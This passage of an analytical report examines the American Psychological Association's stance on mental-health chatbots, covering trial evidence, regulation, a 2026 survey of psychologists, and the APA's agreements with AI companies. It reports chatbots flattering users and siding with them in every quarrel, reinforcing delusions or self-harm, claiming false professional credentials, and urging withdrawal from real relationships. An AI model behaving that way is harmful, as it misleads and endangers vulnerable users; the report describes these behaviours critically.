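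Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear whether the students felt less depressed or anxious. But 57% of Kai's users who began above the usual cut-off for anxiety ended below it, compared with 10% in group therapy. Only about 90 students in each of these two groups began above the cut-off, and a small change can move someone across it.

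Both Kai and Therabot had human oversight. For Kai, licensed clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged as risky and could contact the student. But the Kai trial excluded anyone already in therapy, so it tested the chatbot as the main source of help, which the APA advises against in its advisory. Kai also retained earlier conversations to tailor its replies, contrary to the APA's advice on memory. The trial can't show whether the memory helped.

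The APA wrote in November 2025 that the studies showing possible benefits did not include general-purpose chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, April 2026) did include one. The trial randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, and the difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it does not support the idea that a chatbot must be built for therapy to help.

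The wider evidence is weaker than any of these trials suggests. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative tools. Depression improved by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect, and under a stricter calculation the result was also consistent with no effect. Anxiety did not improve significantly. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people beyond three months. Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, also found a benefit for depression but none for anxiety, which makes Kai's result on anxiety look unusual.

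So far, longer follow-up has not shown that chatbots help. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that a generative chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers did not reduce anxiety or depression over a full year. On this evidence, the APA was right to ask for better trials before anyone treats chatbots as therapy. The trials don't show that chatbots are useless, and they provide little evidence about rare harms because they often exclude the people at greatest risk.

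### Access, medical devices and self-interest

S. Gabe Hatch, the psychologist who compared ChatGPT's replies with those of therapists, fears that regulation will hold back tools that could reach far more people than one clinician can. The federal government estimates that 137 million Americans lived in areas short of mental health professionals at the end of 2025, according to The Washington Times. The advisory's rule, which treats AI tools as an adjunct to an ongoing therapeutic relationship, offers little to people in those areas who have no therapist.

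The APA replies that people without other care are also at greater risk of depending on a chatbot, and that promoting unregulated products instead of investing in human care would be "an abdication of our responsibility". It wants public money to train and keep clinicians, and research into whether AI can safely support patients on waiting lists. Those are reasonable long-term plans, but they don't help people who need care now. Wright had been more flexible in September, telling Congress that therapeutic chatbots can reach "those who might otherwise receive none", though they work best alongside a professional.

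The access objection is persuasive against a literal reading of the adjunct rule. It has almost no force against the ban on false credentials or the demand for crisis protocols, since a chatbot can comfort a lonely person without claiming a medical degree. Audits are harder to judge because they cost money, and Woebot's founder blamed the chatbot's closure on the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements.

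Another objection is that a general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device. Under American law, that classification depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do, and a company that offers help with essays and computer code has not claimed to treat depression. The APA answers that regulators should look at how people use a product. That test alone would cover too much, since people also confide in diaries and search engines. The APA's argument is more convincing when a company knows that many users seek emotional support and designs its chatbot to respond to them.

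Psychologists also have a stake in the outcome, and the APA has come close to acknowledging it. Wright (2025) listed "Replace and/or change human labor" among the challenges and threats of AI in slides for FDA advisers, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. The advisory would give psychologists work throughout the development of chatbots. Yet its standard of evidence could hurt them, because a chatbot that matched therapy in a good trial would be a much stronger competitor. The advisory also has support from outside the profession. The Jed Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity, called it "one of the clearest statements yet" on the subject in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*.

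### What regulators and states have done

The FTC's September 2025 inquiry only partly met Evans's request. He had asked the agency to act against chatbots that pose as professionals to users of any age, but the inquiry concerns the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers. No outcome had been reported by April 2026, when The Washington Times still listed OpenAI, Character.AI, xAI, Snap, Instagram, Alphabet and Meta as under investigation.

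The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. Wright told the committee that the APA knew of no AI chatbot with FDA clearance but expected some soon. Wright also asked for a public list of cleared products and of those the agency has chosen not to regulate actively, so that people could tell them apart. According to Law360, the panel was most comfortable with a chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with a diagnosis. That is close to the APA's preference for supervised use, but the committee only advises the FDA, and a prescription chatbot wouldn't help people who can't get a doctor's appointment.

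States have moved faster on false credentials. Nevada and Illinois have prohibited AI from claiming to provide mental health care, according to AI Standard of Care's *Mental Health Apps*. Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a professional nursing title since January 2026, according to Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist*. From July 2027, Nebraska and Idaho will require a clear notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the AI for a human. Their laws also require operators to have a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm.

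Whether such laws deter a large company depends on how courts count violations. Utah's statute allows a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of Emilie's interactions counted, the maximum fine would exceed $110 million, but the fine for a single violation would be negligible for Character.AI. Rules about titles and notices also don't address sycophancy, because a chatbot could comply with them, admit to being software, and still take the user's side in every quarrel.

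## The 2026 survey of psychologists and the APA's agreements with AI companies

A law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are software does little for patients who already know this and confide in them anyway. In April 2026 the APA asked psychologists how their patients were using chatbots, and on 16 June it published the results with a guide for patients. By the end of the year it had also agreed to work with OpenAI and named four AI companies as supporters of a new research centre. All four make general-purpose chatbots, a type of product that Evans said was unfit for mental health support.

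### What psychologists reported

The APA drew a random sample of psychologists from state licensing lists and its own membership database. Everyone who answered had a doctorate and treated patients. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) reports 1,242 completed responses from more than 19,700 invitations, a rate of 6.3%. The APA's news release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, gives the same rate but mentions more than 22,000 invitations, which would make it 5.6%. The APA probably calculated the rate from the smaller number.

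Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* puts the share of psychologists whose patients use AI at 77%. The release breaks this down by purpose:

| How patients used AI | Psychologists reporting it |
|---|---|
| To diagnose themselves | 39% |
| As an additional mental health professional | 35% |
| For self-discipline, affirmations or reminders | 34% |
| To assist with their treatment | 33% |
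| For fun | 33% |
| For friendship | 22% |
| For an intimate relationship | 13% |

Among psychologists in the APA survey whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 68% said patients had felt supported or validated. But 36% said patients showed some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients.

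The 68% figure could be good or bad news. A patient who feels supported by a chatbot may be getting help through a bad night, or the chatbot may be confirming a mistaken belief. The figure for coping skills is clearer evidence of a benefit, although it is also based on psychologists' impressions.

These are all percentages of psychologists, and one patient is enough for a psychologist to answer yes. If every psychologist saw 40 patients and just under 4% of patients mentioned using AI, about 77% of psychologists would have at least one such patient. The 15% figure for delusions likewise doesn't measure how many patients became delusional. It also doesn't establish that a chatbot was the cause, since someone who is already losing touch with reality may spend more time with a chatbot as a result.

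The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Although the sample was random, psychologists with a striking case to report may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the figures. But the survey also misses AI use that patients don't disclose to their psychologists, and use by people who have no psychologist. Scientific American cites a George Mason University survey in which 54% of respondents said they used AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs, and 15% of all respondents said they did so daily.

 

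The psychologists' own opinions were mixed. Just over half (54%) were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, while 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. Almost all (97%) agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% agreed that they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. Both statements are about what could happen, so a psychologist could reasonably agree with them without having seen a case. Two in five were optimistic that chatbots will help patients when no professional is available.

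Only 24% of the psychologists surveyed thought patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. The APA takes this as a sign that psychologists are confident human relationships offer something AI can't yet replicate. But patients' preferences don't necessarily reflect the quality of care. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that flattered them. Psychologists also have an interest in keeping their patients, which may have influenced their answers.

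### Evans's two comments

Evans told Scientific American that the results reflected psychologists' understanding that current chatbots are not good enough to provide mental health support, and that using them for it carries "very serious risks". In the APA's release, he said that AI tools "grounded in psychological science" and developed with mental health scientists could help meet the demand for care and improve outcomes. He added that such tools work best when they complement a relationship with a licensed professional "who understands how to treat a person, not a prompt".

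The two comments are compatible because the warning is about chatbots that people use now, and the hope is mostly about tools that don't exist yet. Evans told Scientific American that psychologists were not opposed to building on the technology, but that it would take "a lot of work" and he saw nothing good enough on the market. That makes his claim about what works best look premature. To support it, researchers would have to test the same tool with and without a therapist rather than survey psychologists about their impressions.

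His criticism had narrowed slightly. In February 2025 he had called the chatbots' algorithms antithetical to what a clinician would do, and he now said this of "some of the features". He also worried that chatbots sound human, and therefore trustworthy, while giving people wrong information about medical conditions.

Evans wanted companies to pay more attention to members of the general public whose mental health conditions put them at greater risk. Better purpose-built chatbots would not protect those people as long as they keep using ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself would have to change, which is probably the best argument for the APA's later decision to work with OpenAI.

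### The guide for patients

An expert group led by Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina and the APA's former chief of psychology, wrote the guide. It advises people to check any mental health information from AI with a health care practitioner and to keep chatbot use from cutting into sleep, work, school or time with others. It also suggests asking the chatbot for strategies that match research-backed therapies and asking it to challenge the user's thinking. Scientific American mentions two further warnings, about hidden assumptions in how a user frames a question and about chatbots that suggest pulling away from real relationships.

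The guide also describes uses that the APA considers reasonable. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, these include organising one's thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for an appointment.

epocrates calls the guide the field's first attempt to give patients "usable rules rather than blanket warnings". That overstates the change. The American Psychological Association had already accepted in its November 2025 advisory that some products could serve as an adjunct to therapy. With its earlier advisory on adolescents, it had offered parents "Four ways parents can help teens use AI safely", as WCW's *Talking to AI* notes. The APA still says that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified provider. What changed in 2026 was mainly the audience: the November advisory made most of its demands of developers and lawmakers,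 whereas the guide gives users something to do while they wait for either to act.

The advice will probably help careful users most. Someone who is becoming convinced of a delusion is unlikely to ask a chatbot to argue against it. Even people in good health may not keep asking, because participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw the chatbots that questioned them as highly biased. The instruction to check with a practitioner can only help users who have one. The APA has a companion page for clinicians, *Discussing AI use in therapy*, on how to raise the subject with patients.

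### APA Labs and the agreement with OpenAI

Evans argued to the Senate in 2023 that a psychological understanding of people should be central to decisions about AI. Companies make most of those decisions, so acting on his argument meant dealing with them.

One result is APA Labs, a unit inside the organisation that works on psychology and technology. The APA says the unit will give psychology "a voice at the table" with investors, technology companies and the insurers and others who pay for care. The APA also promises to uphold scientific rigour and involve members directly in the work. Its description of the unit includes no budget and no rules on accepting money from companies. The APA promises to balance benefit to society with "sustainable growth", which suggests that it expects the unit to earn income.

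The APA has also started a "digital badge" programme, which reviews the scientific backing and privacy protections of digital mental health tools, including AI products. The programme could give people choosing an app an independent check that they now lack. Its value will depend on whether the APA refuses badges to weak products and on who pays for the reviews, since the APA would have a financial reason to satisfy the companies it reviews if they paid.

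The agreement with OpenAI followed on 6 August 2026. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) says the two had already co-hosted a meeting of clinicians, researchers, educators and young people earlier that year. The planned work includes:

- resources to help parents guide their children's use of AI and recognise when an adult should step in
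- resources for clinicians and school psychologists on spotting and treating overreliance
- meetings with teenagers, families and professionals about how young people use AI and where existing support fails them

OpenAI also expects the work to cover how AI responds to young people in distress and how to design it for their stage of development. Evans said in the announcement that the APA could "say what responsible design looks like", and that the work was about getting this knowledge to "the people building these systems".

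OpenAI's commitments are weaker than that. The company says the work "can help inform" stronger safeguards but doesn't promise to adopt the APA's recommendations. The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy, the fault Evans has criticised most, or the independent audits the APA wanted in 2025. The most concrete plans are for advice to parents and clinicians, which may be useful but wouldn't change ChatGPT itself.

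The announcement doesn't state a sum of money or how long the agreement will last. Performance Golf's *OpenAI and APA Partner to Enhance Youth Mental Health* (2026) says three years, but it is a machine-written summary on a golf company's website and too weak a source to rely on. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the APA may publish findings that the company dislikes.

### Four founding supporters

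By late 2026 the APA had a Center for Behavioral Science and AI. A banner on an unrelated APA web page, *Editorial Fellow*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the centre's founding supporters. The banner links to an announcement about bringing psychological science to the decisions that shape AI, which is close to what Evans told the Senate. The banner gives no details of what the companies contributed or on what terms, though organisations normally use "supporter" for a donor.

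Having four supporters makes the centre less dependent on any one of them, but they share some interests. The APA wants lawmakers to set evidence standards for chatbots regardless of their intended use, and such a rule would impose costs on all four. Two of them, Google and OpenAI, also have connections to the APA's complaints. Google was a party to the settlement with Megan Garcia, and the FTC's inquiry into AI companions covered both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

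The APA's own standard for research makes these arrangements awkward. In written answers to the Senate in September 2025, Prinstein (2025) repeated his testimony's call for research by scientists "free from conflicts of interest". He argued that independence makes such research credible and useful. He also wanted a "formal, mandated mechanism" for independent study, because otherwise knowledge of AI's long-term effects would always lag behind its use. Voluntary support from companies is a poor substitute for such a mandate, since they can withdraw it.

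The agreement with OpenAI doesn't plainly break this standard, because writing a leaflet for parents is not research. But OpenAI says the APA's work will help clarify "what is known, what is uncertain" about AI and young people. If the APA assesses the evidence on a product while working with its maker, readers will need to know who paid for the assessment and who could change it.

Eight months before the agreement, researchers in developmental psychology and AI made a related criticism of OpenAI. In a commentary published by UC Riverside (2025), they called the company's funding for mental health research a "fig leaf". They argued that the grants were too small for good research on these harms, which requires a series of studies, large samples and access to patients. They also objected that OpenAI had recruited "genuinely credible scientists" to advise it privately, as other companies accused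 of harm had done. The same objection would apply to the APA if its advice on design stayed private, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had followed it.

There is still a good case for working with AI companies. The APA can't regulate anyone, and Evans's appeal to the FTC had produced an inquiry with no reported outcome more than a year later. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers a distressed teenager without waiting for Congress. The APA also knows things that engineers may not, such as when reassurance makes a patient worse. Evans was still publicly critical in June 2026, when he said that nothing on the market was good enough, a remark that covered ChatGPT.

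Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the APA's banner includes the terms needed to judge whether the bargain is worth it. The APA could remove much of the doubt by publishing the sums involved, its recommendations and a guarantee that companies can't block its findings. Without these, a company can use the APA's name to reassure people while changing very little, and the APA has something to lose by objecting.

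### A coalition without AI companies

Prinstein has also helped to build a separate organisation, the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, founded by the psychologist Zak Stein. Fairplay (2026), a charity that opposes marketing to children, announced the coalition's launch in February 2026. By October the coalition had dropped "Harms" from its name, and it held its first conference on 19 and 20 October at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

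According to a pre-conference release reported in SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), more than 75 academics from 45 universities would attend. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, lists lawyers, parents and advocacy groups alongside the psychologists. Megan Garcia spoke, and the APA sent representatives. The participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including acute mental illness, dependency and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) presents the result as an agenda for both policy and research.

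The coalition's named backers are the University of North Carolina, Prinstein, Fairplay, the Human Change Foundation, and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology. None is an AI company. In its release, Fairplay gives no sums and doesn't say which backers provide money and which lend only their names or staff. The coalition is therefore more clearly separate from the industry than the APA's centre is, but no more open about its budget.

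Several of the coalition's backers campaign against technology companies, and it describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Its original name implied that harm was already established. The coalition invites adults to submit anonymous accounts of significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after long use of chatbots. These accounts can alert researchers to problems they had not thought of, but they can't show how common harm is because they come from people who already suspect a link.

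The coalition and the APA are not rivals. Scientific American still described Prinstein as the APA's senior science adviser in June 2026, four months after the coalition launched. He has warned users about anything that tries hard to build a relationship with them while its maker profits from their conversations and data.
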